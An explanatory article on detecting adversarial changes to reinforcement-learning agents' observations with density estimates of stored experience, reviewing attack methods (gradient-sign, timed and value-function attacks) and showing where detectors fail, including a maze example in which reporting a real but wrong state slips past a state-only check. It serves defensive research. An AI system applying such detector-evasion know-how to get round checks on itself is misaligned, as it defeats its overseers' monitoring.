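# Detecting altered observations in reinforcement learning with density estimates of past experience, and where such detectors fail

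## Observation attacks, stored experience and density estimates

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. After training, the agent acts on whatever input its sensors or data feeds deliver, and small deliberate changes to that input can make it act badly. One defence records the agent's normal experience, estimates how densely the recorded inputs cover each region of possible inputs, and raises an alarm when a new input falls in a region with few recorded inputs.

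Kernel density estimation, the best-known way to estimate a density, is much older than attacks on the observations of trained agents. It is also called Parzen's window, after a 1962 paper, while the attacks entered the literature in 2017. Villanueva, Villacañas and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Policies Through Density Estimation*, applied density estimates to single steps of an agent's experience. Newer work still includes kernel density among the methods it compares, for instance *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

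### The cart-pole task

The cart-pole task, a small standard problem, can introduce the vocabulary. A pole is attached to a cart by a free hinge, and the agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. The details follow the *Cart Pole* documentation page of Gymnasium, a common library of test environments.

The state is the full description of the environment at one moment. In cart-pole, it consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The observation is what the agent receives about the state. In an undisturbed cart-pole, the observation equals the state and is a row of four numbers such as 0.012, −0.010, 0.023 and 0.015, close to the sample in Gymnasium's *Basic Usage*. In many other tasks, the observation contains less information than the state. For example, a robot may receive a camera image but no direct reading of its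 own speed.

At each step the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force and collects a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The maximum total reward is therefore 500 (200 in an older version of the task).

The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Training searches for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes either the policy itself or the estimates of future reward that determine the policy.

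A transition is one step of experience, consisting of the state, the action, the next state and the reward. If the pole leans one degree to the left and the agent pushes left, the cart moves back under the pole, the lean shrinks, and the agent receives a reward of 1. The physics of the task determines the probability p(s′|s,a) of reaching next state s′ after action a in state s. A detector relies on a reference set of states or transitions recorded while no attack was going on.

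### Changing what the agent observes

An observation attack changes what the agent observes but not the true state. Suppose the pole leans one degree to the left, and the attacker makes the agent observe a lean of two degrees to the right. The agent pushes right, which would be correct if the observation were true, and the real pole falls further to the left.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this situation its usual formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An adversary is a function ν that replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s). The agent draws its action from π(a|ν(s)), while the environment moves on from s. For a fixed policy and a fixed adversary, the expected future reward from state s is

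V(s) = Σₐ π(a|ν(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)],

where R is the reward. The false state appears only inside the policy. The physics and the reward both depend on the true state, which separates this model from older ones in which the environment itself changes, say because the pole has become heavier.

An adversary without limits could show the agent anything, so the model restricts ν(s) to a set B(s) of permitted substitutes. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, B(s) contains every observation whose entries each differ from the true values by at most ε, the attack budget. In each state, the strongest attack substitutes the member of B(s) that leads to the lowest expected reward.

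They show that under the strongest attack there may be no policy that is best in every state at once, because a policy that protects one state can give up value in another. They also show that the damage has an upper bound proportional to the largest difference between the policy's action probabilities at s and at any permitted substitute. An attacker can therefore do little damage to a policy whose action probabilities hardly vary within B(s).

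Small changes to observations can greatly reduce an ordinary policy's reward. On the inverted pendulum, a close relative of cart-pole, the best attack lowered one agent's average reward from 1000 to 92 with a budget of 0.3 in normalised units. On the video game Pong, a budget of 1/255 per pixel, the smallest step in ordinary 8-bit image coding, was enough to lower the score from a perfect 21 to the minimum of −21. The harm depends mostly on the direction of the change. For an agent controlling a simulated one-legged robot, random changes within the budget lowered the reward by about 8%, from 3168 to 2915, while the best attack with the same budget lowered it to 734.

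An attacker who has the policy network can use a gradient to find harmful changes to an observation. The gradient measures how a small increase in each number in the observation would change the probability of the agent's preferred action. The fast gradient sign method then moves every number by the maximum allowed amount, ε, in the direction that makes that action less likely. The resulting change is η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ), where x is the observation and J is a loss that grows as the preferred action loses probability.

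Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, used this method against agents trained with three algorithms on four Atari games. With pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. Once converted to 8-bit images, the altered inputs were indistinguishable from the originals.

An attack is white-box when the attacker has access to the model's internals and black-box when the attacker has none. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) rank gradient attacks as the greatest white-box threat to neural networks. Keeping the policy secret offers only partial protection. Huang and colleagues also trained a separate policy for the same game, computed harmful changes on that substitute and applied them to the target. These changes did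 less damage than white-box ones but still lowered scores considerably in most games. An attack designed to avoid the detector is detector-aware, whatever the attacker knows about the policy.

Some attacks need little computation and rely on timing. In the cart-pole experiments of Villanueva and colleagues, where the maximum reward was 200, random shifts of the state at irregular moments reduced the average reward to about 117. Shifts with the same size limit, applied only when the agent's estimate of future reward was high, reduced it to about 51.

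All these attacks take place during deployment, after training. Poisoning attacks happen during training and corrupt the data from which the agent learns. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the two phases separately. Density detectors are used during deployment and need a clean reference set, because a detector fitted to data recorded under attack would classify the attack as normal.

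Zhang and colleagues hardened the policy instead of monitoring its inputs, by adding a training penalty on actions that change within B(s). On the pendulum, their best agent kept its full reward of 1000 under attack. On the one-legged robot, a hardened agent's reward still fell from 3523 to 1403, which was about twice what the ordinary agent kept. Losses of that size are a reason to use a detector as well.

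### From stored points to a density

A density estimate turns the reference set into a function that is high where stored points are common and low where they are rare. The kernel density estimate, in the form given by Chen (2017), in *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances*, is

p(x) = (1/(n hᵈ)) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h).

Here x₁ to xₙ are the stored points, d is how many numbers describe each point, K is the kernel, and h is the bandwidth. The kernel is a smooth bump, usually the bell curve of the normal distribution. The formula places one bump on each stored point and averages the bumps, and h sets their width. The anomaly score of a new input is the negative logarithm of its density, so rare inputs get high scores. The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

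Suppose the stored experience consists of five pole angles of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 3 degrees, the kernel is the bell curve K(u) = exp(−u²/2)/√(2π), and h = 1. A new observation of 0.5 degrees lies among the stored points, at distances of 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5. The five bumps contribute 0.018, 0.130, 0.352, 0.352 and 0.018, for a total of 0.869. Dividing by five gives a density of 0.174 and a score of 1.75. A new observation of 5 degrees has a density of 0.011, almost all of it from the stored point at 3 degrees, and a score of 4.53.

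Villanueva and colleagues adopted a simple rule that sets the threshold at the lowest density of any stored point. Here that density is 0.092, at 3 degrees, which corresponds to a score of 2.39. The observation of 0.5 degrees therefore passes, and the observation of 5 degrees raises an alarm.

The bandwidth can reverse such verdicts. Here are the same five stored points with two values of h, and a third new angle of 2 degrees:

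| | Score with h = 1 | Score with h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 2.39 | 1.83 |
| New angle 0.5° | 1.75, no alarm | 1.63, no alarm |
| New angle 2° | 2.22, no alarm | 3.14, alarm |
| New angle 5° | 4.53, alarm | 9.84, alarm |

With the narrower bumps, an angle between two stored ones counts as abnormal. The threshold rule adds to the effect because every stored point lies at the peak of its own bump and a new point does not. Chen notes that, in general, too small a bandwidth leaves spurious wiggles in the estimate and too large a bandwidth smooths away real features, while the choice of kernel makes little difference.

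More data allows a smaller bandwidth, but the benefit shrinks as d grows. In Chen's analysis, the error at a point has two parts, which scale as h² and 1/√(n hᵈ). With the bandwidth that best balances them, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d+4)). Halving the error therefore takes roughly 6 times as much data for a single number, 16 times for the four numbers of a cart-pole state, and 64 times for the eight numbers of a state and its successor. The formula also smooths equally in every direction, so a detector has to put positions, angles and speeds on comparable scales first.

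Another drawback of a fixed bandwidth is that it smooths crowded and sparse regions by the same amount (*Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition*, 2026). A nearest-neighbour estimate adapts to these regions. In *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation*, Zhao and Lai (2020) measure the distance from x to its k-th nearest stored point and divide (k − 1)/n by the volume of the ball with that radius. A Gaussian-mixture estimate fits a chosen number of bell-shaped clusters to the reference set and adds up their weighted densities at x.

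### Measuring a detector

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 inputs, 100 are altered and 900 are clean. The detector flags 80 of the altered inputs and 45 of the clean ones. Its detection rate is 80/100, or 0.80, and its false-positive rate is 45/900, or 0.05.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares that the detector classified correctly in each group, here (0.80 + 0.95)/2 = 0.875. Plain accuracy would be misleading because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 90% of the inputs, while its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as chance. But because balanced accuracy gives both groups equal weight, it doesn't show how many alarms are false when attacks are rare.

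Unlike these three figures, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random altered input gets a higher anomaly score than a random clean one. Suppose two altered inputs have scores of 4.53 and 2.22, and two clean ones have 1.75 and 2.39. The altered input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. A high AUROC means that some threshold would separate the groups well, but an operator still has to find it without having seen the attack.

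How quickly a detector raises an alarm also matters. If an attack starts at step 120 and the first alarm comes at step 126, the detection delay is 6 steps. Whether a cart-pole episode is lost in those 6 steps depends on how far the pole already leans. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, uses false-positive rates and delays as diagnostics alongside its detection scores.

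Some attacks raise every score a little and none of them past the threshold. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a test for such cases. In its simplest form it keeps a running total

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā),

where Aₜ is the current anomaly score and Ā the average score on clean data. Let Ā be 1.9 and let the limit for the total be 1.5. Under an attack that holds the score at 2.3, the total climbs through 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 to 1.6, and the alarm comes at the fourth step. A threshold of 2.39 on single scores would never have responded. Many versions also subtract a small allowance at each step, so that ordinary fluctuation does not add up to an alarm.

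*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds CUSUM to a detector called DEXTER and sets the threshold on held-out clean transitions to meet a target false-positive rate. This rate is the share of undisturbed episodes in which the detector raises an alarm, a much stricter measure than the same figure per step. If errors were independent, a per-step false-positive rate of 0.001 would still cause at least one false alarm in about 39% of 500-step episodes.

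### The assumption behind the alarm

Density detection relies on altered inputs landing where clean experience is rare. Neither the kernel formula nor the threshold uses any information about the attacker. Villanueva and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a detector fitted only to clean data cannot overfit to one known attack. The disadvantage is that the detector cannot compare the clean density p(x) with the density q(x) of altered inputs, which would be the best test at any given false-positive rate if q(x) were known. Using p(x) alone treats altered inputs as if they were spread roughly evenly over the space, and an attacker has no reason to spread them that way.

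With the five stored angles and h = 1, the detector misses an attack and flags an unaltered reading. In the attack on the leaning pole, the true angle was −1 degree and the agent observed 2 degrees. The false angle scores 2.22, below the threshold of 2.39, so the detector raises no alarm even though the agent now pushes the wrong way. An unaltered reading of 5 degrees, after a jolt to the cart that is not in the reference set, scores 4.53 and sets off the alarm. A tight attack budget makes missed attacks more likely because it keeps every altered observation close to a true one.

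## A detector based on the density of stored transitions

Villanueva and colleagues built a defence with a detector that flags altered observations and a repair step that replaces them. They tested it on four small tasks from Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole for at most 200 steps. In Acrobot, a two-link arm swings its free end above a line. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In Taxi, a cab on a five-by-five grid collects a passenger and drives to a destination. The agent loses one point per step in Acrobot and Mountain Car, so rewards there are negative and a value nearer zero is better.

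### Recording normal experience

The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which stores Q-values in a table instead of a neural network. A Q-value, Q(s,a), estimates the future reward after action a in state s. The Cart Pole table has 10 bins for the cart's position and 50 for each of the other three variables, or 1.25 million cells in total. The agent visited about 13,700 of them during learning.

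After training, each agent ran for 500 more episodes, choosing a random action 10% of the time, and the transitions from these episodes became the reference set. Without the random actions, the set would contain little except the agent's best path. A single missed attack could then push the agent off that path, and every later transition would look abnormal, whether altered or not.

The detector represents each transition as a row of numbers. In Cart Pole the row has 11 numbers, with four for each of the two states, two for the action and one for the reward. It encodes a push to the left as (1, 0) and a push to the right as (0, 1), so that neither action counts as larger than the other. The detector then measures the Euclidean distance between rows.

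The detector was tried with two common ways of scaling the variables. Min–max scaling sets the smallest stored value of each variable to 0 and the largest to 1. Z-score scaling subtracts the variable's mean and divides by its standard deviation.

### Eight estimators

The authors compared eight estimators, none of which uses a neural network, a choice they made for security reasons.

| Estimator | Density of a new transition | Settings tried |
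|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Average of Gaussian bumps on all stored transitions | Bandwidth from Scott's rule |
| DBSCAN | Number of stored transitions within a fixed radius | Radius from Scott's rule |
| KNN-Hyper | The same number, divided by the size of the reference set and the volume of the ball | Radius from Scott's rule |
| KNN | Lower when the k nearest stored transitions are farther away (sum, mean or maximum distance) | Ten values of k, from 3 to 100 |
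| Gaussian mixture | Weighted sum of bell-shaped clusters | 256 to 2,048 clusters |
| k-means global | Inverse of the distance to the nearest cluster centre | 256 to 4,096 clusters |
| k-means local | The same, relative to the distance of that cluster's farthest member | 256 to 4,096 clusters |
| One-class SVM | No density; a boundary separates normal from abnormal | Four values of ν, which controls how tight the boundary is |

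Scott's rule is a standard formula for kernel width. In its common form, the width is proportional to n^(−1/(d+4)), where n is the number of points and d the number of variables. For 100,000 Cart Pole transitions of 11 numbers each, this factor is about 0.46. DBSCAN is normally a clustering algorithm, but the detector uses only its neighbour count.

DBSCAN and KNN-Hyper are the same detector when their radii are equal. The KNN-Hyper formula is

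p(x) = n(x,a) / (N · V(a)),

where n(x,a) is the number of stored transitions within radius a of x, N is the size of the reference set, and V(a) is the volume of a ball with that radius. With a fixed radius, N and V(a) are the same for every x. The formula therefore multiplies the neighbour count by a constant, which changes neither the ranking of transitions nor the alarms, because the threshold grows or shrinks by the same constant.

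The formula comes from *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation*, which applies it only in sparse regions, where the k-th nearest neighbour is farther away than a. In dense regions, the paper keeps the adaptive nearest-neighbour estimate. Villanueva and colleagues used the fixed-radius formula everywhere, and without the adaptive estimate KNN-Hyper is no different from a neighbour count.

### What the lowest stored density implies

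The threshold described earlier, the lowest stored density, applies to every estimator except the SVM. With a neighbour count, this rule often becomes very simple. Each stored transition counts itself, so its count is at least 1. If one stored transition has no other within the radius, the threshold is exactly 1, and only a count of 0 raises an alarm. The detector then checks a single condition: is any stored transition within the radius? (If stored transitions did not count themselves, the threshold would be 0 and no alarm could ever occur.)

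The five pole angles from the earlier example, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 3 degrees, illustrate this. With a radius of 1.5 degrees, their counts are 2, 3, 3, 2 and 1. The count for 3 degrees includes only that angle itself, so the threshold is 1. A new angle of −3 degrees has one neighbour, at −2, and passes. Without the stored angle of 3 degrees, the threshold would be 2 and the new angle would raise an alarm, so one unusual recording at one end of the range changes the result at the other end.

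The rule also determines the false-positive rate, at least in an ideal case. Suppose N clean transitions set the threshold, the density estimate comes from separate data, and one more clean transition arrives. If the N + 1 densities are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, the new one is the lowest with probability 1/(N + 1). With N = 100,000, the detector raises a false alarm about once every 100,000 steps, or in about 0.2% of 200-step episodes.

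Consecutive steps break this assumption because they resemble each other. Whole episodes are more plausibly exchangeable. If the threshold is the lowest density in 500 clean episodes, a new clean episode has a 1/501 chance, again about 0.2%, of falling below it at some step. In such an episode, anywhere from one step to all 200 may fall below the threshold. The false-positive rate per step can therefore be anything from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 501, with the false alarms bunched in a few episodes.

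The actual procedure also departs from the ideal by fitting the density to the same transitions that set the threshold. Each stored transition adds to its own estimated density, but a new clean transition does not. This makes false alarms more frequent, especially for an estimator flexible enough to follow individual stored points.

### Replacing a flagged observation

When the detector flags a transition, the repair step discards the observed next state and estimates a new one. It searches the reference set for the k transitions that are nearest in state, action and reward. The next state is left out of this search because the attacker may have changed it. The repaired state is a weighted average of the next states of these k neighbours:

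ŝ′ = Σ wᵢ s′ᵢ, with wᵢ = dᵢ / Σ dⱼ,

where dᵢ is the distance to neighbour i. As printed, the formula gives more weight to neighbours that are farther away. Suppose two neighbours lie at distances of 0.1 and 0.3, and their next states have leans of 1 and 2 degrees. The printed weights are 0.25 and 0.75, for a repaired lean of 1.75 degrees. Weights based on the inverse of the distance, the usual choice, would be 0.75 and 0.25, for a lean of 1.25 degrees. A stored transition that matched exactly would have no weight at all in the printed version.

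This may be only a misprint. With k = 1, both versions copy the nearest neighbour's next state, except when the match is exact and the printed formula divides zero by zero. In the paper's tests of eight values of k from 1 to 50, the choice made little difference.

### Three rules for when to attack

The experiments used three attacks that differ in timing. The uniform attack, from Huang and colleagues, originally altered every observation. Villanueva and colleagues set its frequency to 0.5, so it altered about half.

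The value-function attack alters an observation only when the agent's highest Q-value exceeds a limit. Kos and Song (2017) introduced it in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, with an agent playing Pong. Their attack altered about 120 frames per episode and did much more damage than altering every tenth frame, or about 125 per episode.

*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) introduced the strategically timed attack, which alters observations only when the agent strongly prefers one action to another. In Pong, a wrong move does no harm while the ball is far from the paddle, but it can lose the point when the ball is close. On five Atari games, this attack reduced the reward as much as the uniform attack while altering a quarter as many frames. Villanueva and colleagues measured the preference as the gap between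 the highest and lowest Q-values and capped the number of attacks per episode.

The original attacks computed each change from the agent's network, but in the tests of the density detector, all three used random noise in the continuous tasks. They added a random amount between 0 and δ/√d to each variable, where d is the number of state variables and δ limits the total size of the change. In Cart Pole, with δ = 0.1, each variable rose by up to 5% of its range, which is 2.4 degrees for the pole's angle. The noise was never negative, so every altered reading was too high. In Taxi, the attacks moved the cab's observed position by one square.

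Without a defence, the average rewards over 200 episodes were:

| Task | No attack | Uniform | Value-function | Strategically timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 200.0 | 116.7 | 50.8 | 52.8 |
| Acrobot | −141.0 | −171.1 | −178.2 | −180.2 |
| Mountain Car | −99.0 | −149.9 | −188.7 | −154.4 |
| Taxi | 7.8 | −2.3 | −51.4 | −11.1 |

In the paper's Cart Pole experiments, the two timed attacks did more damage than the uniform attack with much less total change per episode, 20 and 22 units against 43. Most of that reduction comes from shorter episodes. The agent receives one point per step, so its score gives the episode length, and the change works out to about 0.4 units per step for all three attacks. In Mountain Car, the timed attacks injected less total change over episodes that were at least as long, so episode length does not explain the reduction there.

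The large loss in Taxi came from a loop. The value-function attack starts when the cab is near its goal, and the altered position keeps the cab from finishing. The cab therefore stays near the goal, where the attack continues until the agent happens to take the right action.

### Detection with perfect repair

To test the detector alone, the authors replaced the repair step with a perfect one. Whenever the detector raised an alarm, the agent received the true state. A false alarm did no harm in this test, since the agent received the same clean observation again. These are the balanced accuracies under the uniform attack in two of the tasks:

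| Estimator | Acrobot, min–max | Acrobot, z-score | Cart Pole, min–max | Cart Pole, z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| DBSCAN | 0.65 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| KNN-Hyper | 0.65 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| KNN | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Gaussian mixture | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| k-means global | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| k-means local | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
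| One-class SVM | 0.53 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

Normalisation mattered as much as the choice of estimator, because it changes which transitions count as close. Switching from min–max scaling to z-scores raised the neighbour count's score from 0.65 to 0.97 in Acrobot but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.63 in Cart Pole. With the better scaling for each task, the neighbour count and the Gaussian mixture both scored above 0.90 in all four tasks.

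Kernel density stayed near chance in Acrobot, although it resembles a neighbour count with a soft edge. The lowest-density threshold probably explains the difference. An isolated stored transition has a density at least as high as the peak of its own bump. Three bandwidths from its centre, a Gaussian bump still has about 1.1% of its peak height, so 90 stored transitions at that distance add up to about one full peak. In a large reference set, an altered transition can therefore pass without any close neighbour, whereas a neighbour count excludes everything beyond its radius.

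KNN has a similar weakness. If one stored transition lies far from its k nearest neighbours, that distance becomes the threshold for every new transition. With a fixed radius, an isolated transition can lower the threshold only to a count of 1.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because they are for the best setting of each estimator, chosen after trying all the settings against the attacks. For KNN, the best setting came from 30 combinations of k and distance measure. An operator who has not seen an attack cannot use this method to choose a setting or to choose between the two scalings.

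### The complete defence

In the complete defence, the actual repair step replaced the perfect one. The authors scored the result with Welch's t, which divides the difference between two average rewards by its standard error. The recovered performance is

(t_D − t_A)/(−t_A) = 1 − t_D/t_A,

where t_D compares the defended agent with the unattacked one, and t_A compares the undefended agent under attack with the unattacked one. A score of 1 means that the defended agent earned the same average reward as the unattacked one. The authors read a score below 0 as a defence that does more harm than the attack.

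The score depends on the spread of the rewards as well as on how much lost reward the defence restores. In Cart Pole under the uniform attack, the average reward over 200 episodes was 117 with a standard deviation of 54, which gives a t_A of about −21.8. Suppose a defence raised the average to 158 with a standard deviation of 20 over the same number of episodes. It would restore about half of the lost reward, but t_D would be −29.7 and the score −0.36, because the smaller spread makes the remaining loss statistically clearer.

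The table gives the recovered performance of the neighbour count (DBSCAN) and the Gaussian mixture, with min–max scaling in Cart Pole and z-scores elsewhere.

| Task and attack | Neighbour count | Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, uniform | 0.96 | −1.71 |
| Cart Pole, value-function | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Cart Pole, strategically timed | 1.00 | −0.29 |
| Acrobot, uniform | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Acrobot, value-function | 1.04 | 1.35 |
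| Acrobot, strategically timed | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Mountain Car, uniform | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Mountain Car, value-function | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Mountain Car, strategically timed | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Taxi, uniform | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Taxi, value-function | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Taxi, strategically timed | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Both detectors restored essentially normal performance in Mountain Car, and the neighbour count did so against two of the three attacks in Cart Pole. The clearest failure was the Gaussian mixture in Cart Pole, where its recovered performance under the uniform attack was −1.71, although it had detected that attack without error when repair was perfect.

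KNN-Hyper and DBSCAN should raise the same alarms, since Scott's rule set both radii, so comparing their scores gives a rough check on the noise. In Acrobot, KNN-Hyper scored 0.47 against the uniform attack and 0.53 against the strategically timed one, while DBSCAN scored 0.62 and 0.74. Differences of about 0.2 in this task may therefore be due to chance.

The Acrobot scores above 1 are also weak evidence of accurate detection. Under the value-function attack, KNN with z-scores reached 1.48, although its balanced accuracy with perfect repair was only 0.52. According to the paper, this attack comes when the arm is near the top and already moving fast, so the agent can finish without an accurate repair.

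### How repair errors build up

A repaired state is also the starting point of the next transition. Suppose the pole leans 1.0 degree and the repair step estimates 1.2. The agent acts on 1.2 degrees. If the next observation is altered too, the repair step looks for stored transitions that start near 1.2 degrees and copies what happened next. The new estimate carries over the first error and adds another. A few more attacks in a row can move the estimate far from the pole's real state.

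An unaltered observation corrects the estimate only if the detector accepts it. The detector evaluates the transition from the wrong lean to the true one, which may be rare in the reference set. If the detector raises an alarm, the repair step discards the correct observation and continues from its own estimate.

Villanueva and colleagues blame the Gaussian mixture's failure on this kind of false alarm. With hundreds or thousands of clusters, the mixture had fitted the clean transitions so closely that it rejected transitions with small repair errors. The problem was not visible with perfect repair, which left no such errors. Villanueva and colleagues suggest using fewer clusters.

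The neighbour count tolerated small errors, but it too failed against the value-function attack in Cart Pole. No estimator scored above 0.12 there under this attack, although most had detected it perfectly when repair was perfect. When the pole is balanced, expected future reward is high from early in the episode, so the attack can alter many observations in a row. In Acrobot, the long runs of attacks come near the end of the episode, when errors have little time to grow.

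### Limits of the test

The paper presents its defence as an answer to the weaknesses of deep reinforcement learning, but its agents used tables instead of neural networks. A tabular agent has no gradient for an attacker to exploit, though it can still fail when noise moves an observation into another cell of the table, perhaps one the agent never visited. In Cart Pole, each angle bin is about 1 degree wide and the noise reached 2.4 degrees, enough to cross two or three bins.

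Random noise is also easier to detect, because it has to be large to do damage. Kos and Song found that random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected an agent playing Pong, while far smaller gradient-based changes succeeded. A detector that counts neighbours may miss such small changes, because it can accept anything within the radius of a single stored transition.

Stronger attacks on a tabular agent were available. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes one that draws random noise several times and keeps the draw with the lowest estimated value. It needs the agent's Q-values but no gradient. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained the attacker by reinforcement learning in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021). They show that, for a fixed policy, there is an optimal attacker that reduces the reward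 to its worst case.

Attackers can also plan ahead. Lin and colleagues used a model that predicts future frames to choose a series of actions leading to a target state, then altered the observations to make the agent take those actions. The agent reached the target in more than 70% of attempts. The density detector was not tested against this kind of planning or against attackers who knew about the detector.

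The paper, which JPMorgan Chase partly funded, was motivated by high-frequency trading, where agents could lose millions if someone altered their observations of the market. None of its experiments uses market data, and the largest state in its four tasks has only four variables.

### Later work

Three of the five authors, Majadas, García and Fernández, returned to the problem with neural-network agents in *Clustering-based attack detection for adversarial reinforcement learning* (2024). They trained deep Q-networks on Cart Pole, Mountain Car and Acrobot, and a tabular agent on a grid. For each task they recorded about 25,000 clean transitions and grouped them into up to 1,024 clusters. Their detector raises an alarm when a transition is farther from the nearest cluster centre than that cluster's members are on average.

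With 1,024 clusters, they report an accuracy of 0.69 to 0.86 across the attacks in Cart Pole, 0.61 to 0.80 in Mountain Car and 0.83 to 1.00 in Acrobot. However, the average distance is a strict limit. Unless all members of a cluster are equally far from its centre, some of the clean transitions that formed the cluster, often a large share, exceed the limit. An agent that stops at the first alarm, as in their algorithm, could therefore stop very early without any attack.

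They also varied a single threshold shared by all clusters, which measures the quality of the scores separately from the choice of threshold. In the grid and Cart Pole, the AUROC was above 0.8 for every attack. Mountain Car was harder because small changes to the observations could mislead the agent without altering its path much.

One of their attacks used reinforcement learning to learn which of several preset changes to apply and when, so as to cause lasting damage with little effort. It was one of the easier attacks to detect because it drove the agent into unfamiliar states. But the detector kept raising alarms in those states after the attack had stopped, which count as false positives. Majadas and colleagues suggest exploring more while recording clean data, the same remedy as the 10% random actions used in 2022. They leave the repair of altered observations to future work.

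Other groups have worked on repairing altered observations. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) combines detection with denoising for neural-network policies in continuous control, and tests the combination against four known attacks. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) uses past data to track which true states are possible, instead of relying on a single repaired state. Its agent then chooses the action with the best worst-case value across those states. For Atari games, it also cleans the observed images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained on valid game states.

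## Why a detector checks transitions and not only states

A density detector can store single states or whole transitions. Storing states is simpler because a state has fewer than half as many numbers as a transition. It works when altered observations differ from anything seen in normal operation. But an attacker can defeat a state check by reporting a state that does occur in normal operation but isn't the agent's current state. Majadas and colleagues demonstrate this with a small maze.

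### A real cell in the wrong place

The maze has three rows and three columns, and a trained agent reaches the goal in four steps. When the agent moves up from the middle cell of the bottom row, s₂₁, it arrives in the centre cell, s₁₁. From step 160 onwards, whenever the agent enters s₁₁, the attacker reports the middle cell of the top row, s₀₁, instead.

Two detectors measure how far each new input lies from the nearest stored one. One stores every cell of the maze, and the other stores every legitimate move. With row and column numbers as coordinates, the distances are:

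| | Clean step | Step under attack |
|---|---|---|
| True move | s₂₁, up, s₁₁ | s₂₁, up, s₁₁ |
| Observed move | s₂₁, up, s₁₁ | s₂₁, up, s₀₁ |
| Distance to nearest stored state | 0 | 0 |
| Distance to nearest stored transition | 0 | 1 |

The state detector raises no alarm because s₀₁ is an ordinary cell. The transition detector has no stored move from the bottom row to the top row. Its closest matches are the moves from s₂₁ to s₁₁ and from s₁₁ to s₀₁. Each shares one cell with the observed move, and its other cell is off by one row.

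In terms of probabilities, leaving out the reward, a transition has the density

p(s, a, s′) = p(s) π(a|s) p(s′|s,a),

where p(s) is how often the agent is in state s. A state detector uses only the overall frequency of s′, which is normal under this attack. The last factor, the probability of reaching s₀₁ by moving up from s₂₁, is zero, and so is the whole product.

The detector can catch this attack without checking the action, because no single move leads from s₂₁ to s₀₁. It would need to check the action if the attacker reported s₂₀, the cell to the left of s₂₁, because a step from s₂₁ to s₂₀ is legitimate after "left" but not after "up".

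A single false report usually produces two impossible transitions, one into the false state and one out of it. Suppose the agent is in s₁₁, but a false report places it in s₀₁. If it then moves right and the attacker leaves the next observation unaltered, the recorded move is a diagonal step from s₀₁ to s₁₂. An evaluation that labels only altered observations as attacks would count an alarm on this second transition as a false positive.

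The example also assumes that s₀₁ is among the stored states. A reference set recorded along one four-step path contains only five of the nine cells, so a state detector would catch a false report of any of the other four.

A similar difference appears in a continuous task with a fault instead of an attacker. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, one test on a simulated moon landing replaced observations with ones from up to ten steps earlier. Each delayed observation was a real state, so kernel density on single states reached an AUROC of only 0.509, close to chance. The error of a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action reached 0.688. In the main comparison, across six tasks and four other faults, removing the action from the paper's own transition detector lowered the average AUROC only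 from 0.958 to 0.949. The paper attributes this small difference to policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state, so the action adds little information.

### Detection as finding a change

Majadas and colleagues treat an attack as a change in the environment that the agent perceives. Without an attack, the agent acts in M = (S, A, T, R), where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, T the transition probabilities and R the reward function. Once the attacker starts altering observations, the next states the agent receives follow a different distribution, Tδ, so the agent appears to be acting in another environment, Mδ = (S, A, Tδ, Rδ).

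M is still the true environment. Zhang and colleagues' model, described earlier, presents the same situation from the outside. The physics stay fixed, and only the policy receives the false state.

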